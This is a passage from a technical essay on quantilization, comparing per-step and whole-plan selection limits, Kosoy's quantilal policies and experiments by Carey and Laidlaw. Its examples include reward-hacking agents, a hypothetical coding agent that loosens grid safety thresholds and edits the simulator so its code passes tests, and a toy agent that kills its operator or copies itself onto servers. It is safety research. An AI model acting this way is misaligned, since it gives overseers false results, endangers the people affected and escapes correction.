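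Now suppose a different machine puts all its catches back every night, so each morning's situation has the same distribution whatever the agent did before. Each day's expected cost can then differ from the base policy's only through that day's action, and the factor for an additive cost is 10 over any number of days. If the machine resets every five days instead, harms can build up within a five-day period but not across periods, so the factor is at most 10^5 however long the agent runs the machine.

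These examples suggest limiting how often the agent reaches each state, as well as how it chooses its actions. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) recommend this for agents that pursue an imperfect reward. Developers of language models usually penalize divergence between the new policy's action probabilities and the old policy's. *Correlated Proxies* proves a lower bound on the improvement in true reward when the penalty applies instead to the states and actions that the policy visits, and this kind of penalty worked better in the paper's experiments.

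### Kosoy's game against the worst penalty

A Markov decision process is a model in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action. The **occupancy distribution** Z_π gives the share of time the process spends in each state under a policy π. If later steps matter less, a discount factor λ below 1 gives step n a weight proportional to λ^n.

Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, solves a version of quantilization for these models. Each state s has a known reward R(s) and an unknown, nonnegative penalty P(s). The designers assume only that the base policy's average penalty is at most 1. The agent chooses a policy π, an adversary then chooses the worst penalty that fits this assumption, and the agent receives the average of R − ηP over the states it visits, where η sets how much the penalty counts. If η is the average amount by which the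 reward overstates the true value under the base policy, the agent's guaranteed result is a lower bound on its true performance.

As with a single choice, the worst case puts the whole penalty where the probability ratio is largest. The adversary picks the state with the largest value of Z_π(s)/Z_B(s), where Z_B is the base policy's occupancy distribution, and sets the penalty there to 1/Z_B(s). The agent's average penalty then equals that ratio, so the agent should choose the policy that maximizes

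(average reward under Z_π) − η · max over s of Z_π(s)/Z_B(s).

Kosoy calls such a policy *quantilal*. For a single choice, the same trade-off gave the guarantee E_Q[U] − k/q. Here the ratio, which compares shares of time spent in states, replaces 1/q.

Later work found the same structure in ordinary reinforcement learning, where developers often add a term to the objective that keeps a policy random or close to a reference policy. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, prove that the best policy under such a term is also a best policy for a worst-case reward chosen by an adversary. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) describes the game in nearly Kosoy's terms: the agent chooses an occupancy distribution and the adversary changes the rewards. This adversary is penalized for its changes, whereas Kosoy's has a fixed budget.

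On the machine with six catches, Kosoy's objective leads to very different behavior from per-step quantilization. A human releases at least one catch in a tenth of runs, at least two in a hundredth, and so on. If the agent keeps every ratio at or below 10, it can release the first catch in every run, but that uses up the whole factor of 10, so it must then release each later catch no more often, on average, than the human would. The machine therefore breaks at most once in 100,000 runs.

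### Why the solution is random and has no top fraction

An ordinary optimal policy in a Markov decision process never needs to randomize, but a quantilal policy usually does, because the adversary can concentrate the costs on any choice that a policy always makes.

Suppose a salesman spends every other day at the office and visits one of three towns on the days in between. A visit earns 10 in town A, 8 in town B and 2 in town C, and a day at the office earns nothing. The base policy picks A 10% of the time, B 30% and C 60%. With η = 0.5, the guaranteed results are:

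| Policy | Average reward per day | Largest occupancy ratio | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always visit A | 5.00 | 10 | 0.00 |
| Always visit B | 4.00 | 3.33 | 2.33 |
| Base policy | 2.30 | 1 | 1.80 |
| Visit A 25% of the time and B 75% | 4.25 | 2.5 | 3.00 |

The mixture in the last row is the quantilal policy. It is also what a quantilizer with q = 0.4 would do if it chose among the towns.

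It differs from the top 40% of the base policy's time by reward, which consists of the days in A and B and two thirds of the days in C, with no office days. The salesman cannot spend his time that way, since every second day is an office day. If an agent could achieve any distribution over states, the solution would be an ordinary quantilizer that samples from the best states. In general, an agent can achieve only some distributions, and it may need to pass through poor states to reach good ones. A road to several good towns may earn nothing itself, but the limit on time spent there affects every trip. Ranking the states by reward therefore doesn't determine which ones to keep.

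Although the solution has no simple description, Kosoy proves that a quantilal policy always exists and that it can be Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current state and the step number. The proof takes any policy that depends on the full history and averages its action probabilities over all histories that lead to the same state at the same step. The averaged policy has the same occupancy distribution as the original, and the objective depends only on that distribution. With geometric discounting (the λ^n weights), similar averaging over steps gives a stationary policy, which depends only on the current state.

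Finding the policy is also practical for models of moderate size. Kosoy first showed how to approximate it to any accuracy in polynomial time, so the work grows only as a power of the size of the model. Kosoy then gives an exact method based on linear programming, a standard technique for maximizing a linear quantity under linear constraints. The unknowns are the guaranteed result V and the share of time φ(s, a) that the agent spends in each state s taking each action a. The method maximizes V subject to these conditions:

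- The shares are never negative and sum to 1.
- They are consistent with the starting state and the transition probabilities, so that some policy can produce them.
- They are zero in any state that the base policy never visits.
- For every other state s, V is at most the average reward minus η times the ratio of Σ φ(s, a), summed over actions, to Z_B(s).

The policy then takes action a in state s with probability proportional to φ(s, a). A model with 1,000 states and ten actions has 10,001 unknowns, whatever the discount factor.

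Kosoy also proves that the guaranteed result converges to a finite value as λ approaches 1 if the base policy is stationary. It is never below the base policy's average reward minus η. A longer effective horizon therefore does not require a weaker guarantee. This is because the agent directly limits the ratio between a state's weights under the two policies, not because of discounting. In the example with catches, the discount reduces the broken state's weight equally under both policies, so the ratio does not change.

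### From whole runs to states, but not back

A limit on whole trajectories is always at least as strict as a limit on occupancy. Suppose that no trajectory is more than M times as likely under π as under the base policy. With w_n as the weight of step n,

Z_π(s) = Σ w_n · P_π(the state at step n is s) ≤ Σ w_n · M · P_B(the state at step n is s) = M · Z_B(s).

The inequality holds because the probability of being in s at step n is the sum of the probabilities of all trajectories that pass through s at that step. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) use the same argument for state-action pairs in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* and note that the difference between the two limits can be exponential.

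A whole-plan quantilizer therefore has an occupancy ratio of at most 1/q. If the ranking utility is also a sum of rewards for states, an agent that optimizes under the occupancy limit alone earns at least as much, because every policy that satisfies the stricter limit on whole plans also satisfies the occupancy limit. But the designers lose the stricter limit's protection against harms that are not sums over states.

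*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) gives an example that shows how much protection that can be. An agent moves around a ring of states. The base policy steps clockwise with a fixed probability, say 0.9, and the new policy steps counterclockwise with the same probability. If both start at a random state, by symmetry they spend equal time in every state, so the occupancy ratio is exactly 1. If occupancy counts actions as well as states, the largest ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9. But the new policy makes a run of ten counterclockwise steps 9^10, or about 3.5 billion, times as likely, and each further step multiplies this by 9. If the harm comes from ten counterclockwise steps in a row, a penalty on states cannot represent it.

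The timing of visits can also matter. Suppose the base policy spends exactly one step in a restricted room in every 100-step run. Another policy stays in the room for all 100 steps in one run out of a hundred and never enters it in the others. Both spend 1% of their time there on average, but only the second policy could cause a harm that takes 50 visits in one run.

Putting the relevant history into the state solves this problem. In the ring, the state could include a count of consecutive counterclockwise steps, with a penalty when the count reaches ten. If the state records the whole history, the two limits become the same. Jia and colleagues point out that this happens in language models that generate one token at a time, because the last state contains the full text. For such a model, a limit on the occupancy ratio at the final step is a limit on whole outputs.

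The share trader example shows the drawbacks of this remedy. If the state leaves out the other computer's file, the occupancy limit constrains only how often the agent buys and sells, so an agent that writes the dangerous program can still satisfy it. If the state includes the file, the limit makes the disaster almost impossible, because the base policy almost never reaches the state with the finished program. But a file of a million bits has 2^1,000,000 possible contents, so the linear program is too large to solve even though it is polynomial in the number of states. The designers would also have to know that the file matters, whereas quantilization was appealing because they did not need to know where the harm lies.

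Some costs that are not additive can still be bounded without the full history. Jia and colleagues prove a bound for the square of a total to which each step contributes between −1 and 1. The expected square grows at most in proportion to T³ times the largest state–action ratio, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. For 100 steps and a ratio of 10, this is about ten million, which is a poor guarantee but far below 10^100. The square of a total involves only pairs of steps, so it resembles the case k = 2 in independent games.

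A bound on the state–action ratio does little to limit harms that depend on every step. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study tasks in which a run succeeds only if all its steps succeed. They prove that an agent that learns from fixed records of whole runs may need a number of runs that grows like 2^T, even if the state–action ratio stays constant. For example, suppose that each step has two options and the records come from a coin-flipping policy. The right option appears half the time at each step, so the ratio is only 2, but with 30 steps a fully successful run appears about once in a billion runs. A disaster that needs 30 particular actions has the same structure, so a ratio of 2 at every step does almost nothing to limit it.

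### Choosing a state and staying there

Everitt and colleagues applied quantilization to states a year before Kosoy, under stronger assumptions about the environment. Their agent observes a reward between 0 and 1 in each state, but the observed reward is corrupt in at most m of the N states, where the true reward may be zero. The agent moves at random until it has visited every state. It then picks a state at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, goes there and stays.

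The guarantee needs an environment without traps, in which the agent can reach every state from every other and can remain wherever it likes. It also needs plenty of good states: for every δ, at most a share δ of the states may have a true reward below δ. At least (1 − δ)N states then pass the threshold, and in the worst case m of them are worthless. The agent's long-run average reward is therefore at least

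δ · (1 − m/((1 − δ)N)),

which is highest at δ = 1 − √(m/N), where it equals (1 − √(m/N))². If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the guarantee is about 0.94.

This is an ordinary quantilizer whose base distribution is uniform over states. At that threshold it keeps at least 3.2% of the states, so no state becomes more than about 32 times as likely as under the base distribution, and the agent settles in a corrupt state at most 3.2% of the time. A longer horizon does not weaken the bound because the agent selects a state only once.

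However, the guarantee covers long-run averages, so it doesn't cover what happens while the agent explores. An agent that must visit every state will also visit the state where the machine breaks. Kosoy's ratio includes those visits and compares them with a policy that people trust rather than with a uniform distribution.

What the agent randomizes over matters as much as how strongly it selects. Everitt and colleagues describe a choice among many actions, one of which leads to a good state while all the others lead to a corrupt state with a slightly higher observed reward. An agent that adds randomness to its choice of action nearly always ends up in the corrupt state, while an agent that chooses evenly between the two states ends up there half the time.

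The same problem affects random choices among high-reward policies. If there are many ways to reach and leave one corrupt state, most of the best-scoring policies may get their reward from it, so sampling among them does not help. Whole-plan quantilization with a uniform base distribution over policies would have this weakness. Its 1/q bound would still hold, but policies drawn from the base distribution would visit the corrupt state so often that the bound would guarantee little.

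For environments where the agent cannot stay in one place, Everitt and colleagues therefore assign each candidate policy a set of states that doesn't overlap with any other policy's set. Every state in a set must supply a fair share of its policy's reward, and the agent picks a policy with probability proportional to the size of its set. This makes a policy that collects reward from many states more likely to be chosen than one that relies on a single suspicious state. The bound is weak where the agent spends most of its time traveling, because no state then supplies much reward. The method also requires estimating the value of every stationary policy, and Everitt and colleagues call it unsuitable for practical use.

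They tested the simpler agent on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, one to four goal tiles were worth 0.9, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs. The comparison agent uses Q-learning, a standard method that maximizes observed reward. The last row gives the calculated reward for an agent that picks evenly among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile.

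| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Even choice (calculated) | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

With two or four goal tiles, the quantilizing agents come close to the calculated values. With one goal tile, they fall short, and the agents with higher thresholds do worst. The theorem does not apply to this grid, because most tiles have a low reward. Individual runs vary widely, with standard deviations of 0.32 to 0.45 for two or four goal tiles. An agent that selects once and then stays put earns either about 0.9 per step or nothing for the rest of the run.

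## When step-by-step selection amounts to strong optimization

An agent that selects at every step applies more total selection the longer it runs, while an agent that selects only once applies a fixed amount. The total is usually measured in bits. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) defines optimization power in bits as the base-2 logarithm of 1 divided by the share of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of an agent that achieves the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the share is 1/4 and the agent has exerted 2 bits of optimization power.

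For plans, Yudkowsky suggests asking how improbable such a high expected utility would be among all possible plans. With the base distribution as the standard of probability, selection from the top fraction q is worth log2(1/q) bits. That is 3.3 bits for q = 0.1, whether the option is a single trade or a plan for the whole year. Per-step selection over T steps is worth up to

T · log2(1/q) bits,

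which is the logarithm of the cost bound q^(−T). For q = 0.1 and T = 100, it comes to 332 bits.

This is an upper limit for two reasons. First, a step whose top action has base probability 0.5 adds only 1 bit, and a forced step adds none. Second, some of the bits don't improve the result. In the model with 100 independent trades, the per-step agent gains 175 on average, and a plan drawn from the base distribution has a probability of about 3 × 10^(−69) of doing that well. This is 228 bits by Yudkowsky's measure. The remaining 104 bits come from the agent making only good trades, while a plan could reach the same total with a mixture of superb and mediocre ones.

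A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that the measure doesn't account for the number of trials. This omission matters for per-step selection because, as in the trading model, 1,000 candidates are enough for 100 steps, while a single whole-plan draw with the same cost bound would take 10^100 samples. Selecting step by step therefore makes strong optimization computationally feasible and also removes the guarantee against it.

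### The argument that a quantilizer is an optimizer with a short output

One argument against quantilizers holds that a q-quantilizer is equivalent to a perfect optimizer that can output only about log2(1/q) bits. The equivalence is approximate and allows a fixed number of extra bits on either side.

Suppose the options are computer programs and the base distribution fills them with random bits. A strategy that takes n bits to write down has a base probability of roughly 2^(−n), because any program that starts with those n bits carries it out, whatever bits follow. If q is no larger than that probability, everything in the top q fraction is at least as good as the best n-bit strategy, so the quantilizer does at least as well as an optimizer with n bits of output.

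The other half uses a list of strategies drawn from the base distribution by a pseudorandom generator that anyone can rerun. If the list has a few times 2^n entries, it almost certainly contains a strategy from the top 2^(−n) fraction of the distribution. That strategy's position in the list takes about n bits to write down, so an optimizer with slightly more than n bits of output can specify it.

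If this is right, quantilization adds nothing to the older proposal of controlling an AI by restricting what it can output, which MIRI's researchers had already found unsatisfactory. The problem looks worse when each step is quantilized separately. One draw from the top tenth of plans corresponds to a choice among ten options, or about 3.3 bits, while 100 separate draws correspond to 332 bits, enough for a 41-character message from a perfect optimizer.

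The main objection concerns the base distribution. Random motor commands almost never get a robot to make coffee, so a quantilizer over them needs an extremely small q to succeed. But if people steer the robot with a joystick and succeed half the time, a 0.25-quantilizer over their behavior does better than they do. It resembles an optimizer with 2 bits of output, but those bits only choose among four human attempts. The first half of the argument fails in this case because a human base distribution doesn't give every short program a probability of 2^(−n). Describing the system as a quantilizer rather than an optimizer also suggests different machinery inside the AI, and so perhaps a different chance that it attacks the hardware it runs on.

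A per-step quantilizer over human actions is then like an optimizer that sends a person 100 messages of 3.3 bits, each selecting one of about ten things the person might do next. No single message can reliably bring about something the person would almost never do, but together the messages can spell out a plan that no person would follow. Four tests help show whether an agent uses its bits this way.

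### Is the best action common enough to take every time?

If q is at or below the base probability of the best-ranked action, a q-quantilizer always takes that action, so the step is plain maximization. For example, when two actions are equally likely, even a 0.5-quantilizer always takes the better-scoring one. The trader who buys or sells a share each minute faces this kind of choice a million times in a row.

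Rare actions behave differently, as an example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) helps to show. A language model can produce three outputs. Two are ordinary, with base probability 0.49 each and true acceptability of 0.9 and 0.6. The third is a "hack" with base probability 0.02 and acceptability 0.4. A faulty reward gives them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the hack ranks first. The paper shows that exponential reweighting ends up producing only the hack as the optimization pressure grows. A quantilizer with the same ranking gives these results:

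| q | Probability of the hack | Expected acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 0.02 or less | 1 | 0.40 |

Moderate selection helps because it removes the mediocre output. Selection at q = 0.05 is worse than none, and at q = 0.02 the quantilizer is a maximizer. Exponential reweighting also depends on the size of the hack's lead, which is only 0.02 here, so β must reach about 160 before the hack is as likely as the best ordinary output.

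A moderate fraction becomes riskier when the agent selects repeatedly. If an agent produces ten outputs at q = 0.1, at least one is a hack 89% of the time, compared with 18% for the original model.

### How far ahead does the ranking look?

An agent that maximizes at every step isn't necessarily a strong optimizer, because it may be maximizing something shortsighted. Three natural scores for an action partway through a run are its immediate reward, the expected total reward if the base policy makes the remaining choices, and the expected total reward if the agent keeps selecting actions.

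Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, describe an agent that controls two switches at a railroad junction. People value the result at 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 if only the second train turns and 0.4 if only the first one turns. If both turn, they crash, and the value is 0. The agent's score is correct for the first three settings but gives the crash 1.0. Suppose a human operator turns each train one time in ten, independently, and the agent sets the first train's switch before the second's, with q = 0.1. The operator causes a crash one time in a hundred. For the agent, it depends on the ranking:

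| How the agent ranks the first switch | Score for straight | Score for turning | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Total if the operator sets the second switch | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Total if the agent selects the second switch | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1 |

With immediate reward, both settings of the first switch tie, since no score arrives until both switches are set. The agent therefore copies the operator and turns the first train one time in ten. When it does, turning the second train scores best, and the agent always turns it. If the ranking assumes that the operator will finish the job, turning the first train scores poorly, because the operator would usually leave the second going straight. If the ranking assumes further selection, the agent turns the first train because it can count on turning the second and causing the crash. A 0.1-quantilizer over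 both switches at once causes a crash one time in ten.

The per-step quantilizer maximizes the total score, as in the last row of the table, whenever the best action has base probability of at least q in every situation and the ranking assumes that selection continues at later steps. At the last step, it takes the best action. At the step before, it therefore ranks actions by the best total each can lead to, and again takes the best one. The same reasoning applies to every earlier step.

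With more switches, a single error in the score is easier to miss. Cross and colleagues consider designers who test a score by limiting the share of settings where it differs from what people value. They prove that if people rate no setting as perfect, any test that allows even one wrong setting can pass a score whose unique best setting is the worst one for people. With twenty switches, that is one setting out of 1,048,576. If the base policy flips a coin for each switch, a per-step quantilizer with q = 0.5 will choose that setting every time, provided it ranks its options on the assumption that it will also quantilize the later switches. If its ranking assumes coin flips for the remaining switches, the error adds only about two millionths to the score of the first choice.

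Cross and colleagues define catastrophe by what happens as optimizing power grows without limit, and they recommend designs that restrict this power, such as quantilizers. A whole-plan quantilizer with q = 0.5 does restrict it, since it reaches the wrong setting at most about twice in a million runs. A per-step quantilizer with the same q reaches the limit of unrestricted optimization.

### Is the total factor larger than the disaster's rarity?

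Rarity can also be measured in bits. The operator's one-in-a-hundred crash is 6.6 bits rare, and two selections at q = 0.1 add up to 6.6 bits, just enough to make the crash certain. Once the total selection in bits matches or exceeds the disaster's rarity, the per-step bound no longer limits the risk.

However, having enough bits doesn't make a disaster likely. *The murderous shortcut* (Kwa, 2024) describes a game in which an agent has to place N toy bricks in a row while a human operator is present. At each step, the base policy places a normal brick with probability 1/4, a wobbly brick with probability 1/4, and otherwise almost always does nothing, which fails the task. With probability 10^(−20), it presses a button that kills the operator and also places a normal brick. The agent always completes the task, which Kwa models by conditioning the base policy on success. This is in effect one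 whole-plan selection, with q equal to the base policy's chance of success.

A tower of 75 bricks then requires about 75 bits of selection, while selecting the action that kills the operator at any one step would take only about 66. Yet the agent kills the operator with a probability of about 1.5 × 10^(−18), twice the probability over 75 steps under the base distribution. Pressing the button places a brick just as the ordinary actions do, so killing the operator does not make success more likely. Kwa calculates that the operator is safe until the tower is about 10^20 bricks tall.

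### Does selection favor the actions that the disaster needs?

Kwa then changes one rule so that the operator, now clumsy, knocks the tower over if it contains any wobbly brick. Only normal bricks work while he is alive, but both kinds work once he is dead, so each later brick is twice as likely to be usable. The odds that a successful plan includes killing him therefore double with each extra brick, and at 75 bricks the agent kills him more than 99% of the time. Training would have to reduce the base probability of pressing the button to about 2^(−1000) to make a 1,000-brick tower safe.

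Kwa expects the same of real actions that increase an agent's power. An agent that copies itself onto a thousand servers has more ways to succeed for as long as the copies run. The pattern also holds in several variants of the game, such as when the agent can press the button only on its first turn, or when the task is a maze with a murderous shortcut that halves the distance.

Suppose a per-step quantilizer with q = 0.1 plays this game and ranks each action by the chance of finishing the tower if the base policy takes over. The button ranks first, but its probability rises only from 10^(−20) to 10^(−19). Normal bricks rank next and fill the rest of the top tenth. The agent finishes a 75-brick tower almost every time and kills the operator with probability at most 7.5 × 10^(−18), even though the general per-step bound gives no guarantee after 20 bricks. The conditioned agent, by contrast,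 presses the button on its first move about half the time. No per-step quantilizer with q = 0.1 can do that, because it never makes an action more than ten times as likely as the base policy would in the same situation.

So selection at each step can protect well against a disaster that needs one extremely rare action. It protects poorly against a disaster that needs several moderately rare ones. Consider a disaster that needs five particular actions at five separate steps, each with base probability 0.05. The base policy takes all five with probability

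0.05^5 = 0.0000003125,

or about 3 in 10 million. If every one of them is in the top tenth at its step, a 0.1-quantilizer takes each with probability 0.05/0.1 = 0.5. The disaster's probability is then

0.5^5 = 0.03125,

or about 3 in 100. Selection has made it 100,000 times as likely. If the base policy repeated the task again and again, it would need over two million runs before a disaster became more likely than not. The per-step agent needs 22. A 0.1-quantilizer over whole plans causes the disaster at most about 3 times in a million runs.

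The result depends on where the dangerous actions fall in the ranking. Suppose there are many of them at each step, with a total base probability of 0.05, and a share r of that probability lies in the top fraction. The agent then takes a dangerous action with probability

0.05 · r/q.

The table shows what this does to the disaster for q = 0.1:

| Share of dangerous actions in the top tenth (r) | Probability at each step | Probability of all five | Factor |
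|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 1 in 100 million | 1/32 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 3 in 10 million | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,125 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3 in 100 | 100,000 |

When danger is unrelated to the ranking, the top tenth contains exactly a tenth of the dangerous actions. Then r equals q, the two cancel, and the agent is as likely as the base policy to take a dangerous action. This holds for any q and any number of steps, as long as danger stays unrelated to rank after every history. The expected cost doesn't rise, even though the general bound over 100 steps is 10^100. The exponential bound is therefore a worst case, and a poor forecast unless there is reason to think selection favors the harm.

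Even a weak tendency toward dangerous actions can make a disaster much more likely if the disaster needs many of them. With r = 0.11 instead of 0.1, each dangerous action becomes only 1.1 times as likely, but a disaster that needs 100 of them becomes about 14,000 times as likely. Anyone who examined the agent's behavior one step at a time would have trouble noticing the small increase at each step.

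Harm and score are often related because the harmful action is an easy way to raise the score. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that manages the software for an energy grid. Its objective counts outages and checks whether the code passes tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. The loosened thresholds would fail the tests, so it edits the simulator as well. Both actions raise the score, and together they create a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. For this kind of harm, r is likely to be close to 1.

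### Is moderation at each step worth having?

Taylor suspects that independent quantilization is usually not dangerous. The case r = q supports this, since most ways for actions to combine into a disaster are unrelated to profit or any other utility used to rank actions. The energy grid example counts against it, and designers rarely know in advance which kind of harm they face.

A more skeptical answer is that a chain of 100 actions, each at the 99th percentile of what people do, is not a 99th-percentile policy. In the model with 100 trades, a plan at the 99th percentile gains 23, while a plan made up of 100 trades that are each at the 99th percentile gains 233. No human trader would come close to the second figure, so a record of how human plans turn out is little evidence that such a plan is safe. On this view, moderation at each step might still be worth something. People who want an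 AI to cure cancer want a result outside the normal human range, and an agent that pursues it through only moderately unusual actions might have advantages that nobody understands well yet.

An agent that finds a one-in-a-billion cure half the time must have a cost bound of at least 500 million, however it selects. MIRI's summary of Taylor's work notes that a quantilizer is unlikely to reduce cancer rates by giving people some other fatal illness, because that strategy has very little probability under the base distribution. But if the base distribution is human behavior, a cure that no person would think of also has very little probability.

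Designers who want such results must give up the small bound and choose between one strong selection over plans and many mild selections over actions. For a given gain, the strong selection has the lower worst-case harm, but the brick tower shows that it can do much more actual harm if a single drastic action opens up many ways to succeed. Many mild selections prevent the agent from relying on that action but let it combine moderately rare ones, as in the five-action disaster. Mild selection at each step is therefore most useful when the main danger is a drastic action that people would almost never take in any situation, and least useful when harm builds up from steps that each look ordinary.

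A plan made of ordinary steps can still be very strange as a whole, because the agent chooses the pattern the steps form. Low probability alone isn't alarming. If rain is as likely as not each day, any exact record of a month's weather has a probability of about one in a billion. Ten coins on a table would all land heads up by chance only once in 1,024 times, but a visitor who saw them would conclude that someone had arranged them. The share trader's million ordinary trades could likewise be arranged to contain a program.

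Gradual change during training raises a similar disagreement. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that quantilizers become more dangerous to the same extent that they become more powerful. With strong selection, a model trained on human writing might imitate scientists more capable than any who exist, or a deceptive AI posing as a scientist. One commenter suggested training the model on its own outputs so that the standard for fairly good research rises gradually. If each round keeps the top tenth of outputs and the model learns to reproduce their distribution exactly, six rounds amount to one selection at q = 0.000001. The post's author was not reassured, because there may be a continuous path from a median human to a very dangerous model. Another commenter defended a narrower use of quantilizers, as a safer alternative to other kinds of AI when the base distribution is safe and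 light selection is enough.

A formal result by Marklund and colleagues supports moderate optimization. They start from a distribution over the best policies available to an agent that knows nothing about its environment or its designers' wishes, and penalize the Kullback–Leibler divergence from that distribution. They prove that, under a mild condition, some objective and some positive amount of optimization pressure give better results than the starting point, even if the objective contains very little information about what the designers want. Because the penalty applies to the agent's distribution over complete policies, the result does not support a fixed allowance at every step.

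## What experiments show about limits on steps and limits on whole runs

A search of arXiv, including papers from 2026, found no experiment that runs per-step and whole-plan quantilization on the same task, though one may exist. Everitt and colleagues tested a quantilizing agent in a gridworld, but the agent selects one state and stays there, so the test doesn't cover repeated selection. The closest evidence comes from experiments that test only one of the two methods or use a related limit, such as a penalty or best-of-n.

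### Selecting whole runs and imitating them step by step

Carey's 2019 experiment is probably the closest test of whole-plan quantilization. Carey took records of people playing three simple games and kept the top fraction of complete runs by ranking utility. A neural network then learned to predict the player's action at each moment of those runs, and the agent followed its predictions. Carey compared this agent with an imitator that learned from all the runs and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the ranking utility.

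| Game | Recorded runs | Ranking utility | True performance | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Staying up and moving forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

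The quantilizers had better true performance than the maximizer in all three games. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than the imitator, but larger values of q hardly helped. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The plotted results cover q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five random seeds each. The description of the methods gives a range of 0.125 to 0.5, so the only clear gain over imitation came from a value outside the stated range.

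By Carey's theorems, quantilization should help most in Video Pinball, where the omitted term can only be a harm. The result there was poor, possibly because the agent had too little data. At q = 0.01, it learns from about 38 runs in Hopper but only about four in Video Pinball. Lowering q should raise the ranking utility. It did in the other two games but had no clear effect in Video Pinball, so the network there may have failed to reproduce the runs it learned from.

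Even a perfect imitator of single actions can fail to reproduce the selected runs. Suppose that half of a trader's top-tenth runs buy on Monday and sell on Tuesday, and the other half do nothing. An imitator that sees market prices but not its own earlier trades buys half the time on Monday and sells half the time on Tuesday, so it buys and never sells in a quarter of its runs. If the trader buys and never sells once in 10,000 runs, the imitator does so 2,500 times as often, whereas a 0.1-quantilizer that draws a whole plan never does.

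An imitator that remembers its earlier trades avoids this problem, as long as luck doesn't affect which runs reach the top tenth. Now suppose the imitator lacks that memory and sees only the current state and the step number. If it imitates perfectly and the environment is deterministic, the averaging Kosoy uses shows that it spends the same share of time in each state as the selected runs. Additive costs then grow by at most a factor of 1/q, but harms that depend on a whole sequence can grow by more.

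Real imitators also make mistakes. One that errs on 1% of steps makes at least one error in 87% of 200-step runs, and an error can lead to situations that none of the selected runs contain.

The Hopper agent departs from quantilization in another way. Players could push each of three joints forward, push it backward or leave it alone. The trained agent applies the average of these pushes, weighted by the probabilities its network predicts. If the network gives forward a 60% chance and backward 40%, the agent pushes forward at a fifth of full force, which no player could do. The base distribution gives that action zero probability, so no finite cost bound applies. The Hopper result, Carey's clearest success, shows that imitating selected runs can improve performance, but it doesn't test the 1/q guarantee.

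### Penalties on actions and penalties on states

Laidlaw and colleagues directly compare restricting an agent's actions with restricting the states it visits. Each of their agents maximizes an imperfect reward minus a multiple of its divergence from a base policy, so none of them is a quantilizer. A large enough reward can outweigh any such penalty, whereas a quantilizer's limit on probability ratios stays fixed however large the reward is.

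The experiments use both the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and the chi-squared divergence (the agent's average probability ratio minus 1). The chi-squared divergence penalizes large ratios much more than KL does, but it doesn't cap them. A 0.1-quantilizer typically has a chi-squared divergence of 9, and it makes a one-in-a-million option at most ten times as likely. Another policy with the same divergence could choose that option 0.3% of the time, about 3,000 times as often as the base policy.

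The experiments cover five tasks:

- In a traffic simulator, the agent controls a few cars among human drivers. Its reward is average speed, while the true goal is short commutes. Without a penalty, it stops a car on the on-ramp forever, which keeps the highway fast and strands everyone behind.
- In a pandemic simulator, the agent sets the level of lockdown, and its reward leaves out some political costs.
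- In a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, the agent gives insulin. The true reward measures the patient's health risk, but the agent's reward gives priority to saving money on insulin.
- In a gridworld, the agent waters tomatoes, but it can also stand in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered.
- A language model answers prompts. A small reward model supplies its reward, and a larger one stands in for the true reward.

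The researchers trained each agent with five random seeds at several penalty strengths. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) at each method's best strength. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
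| Penalty on actions, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Penalty on actions, chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| Penalty on states, KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | 7.07 | – |
| Penalty on states, chi-squared | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 | – |
| Penalty on states and actions, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | – |
| Penalty on states and actions, chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | – |
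| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | – |

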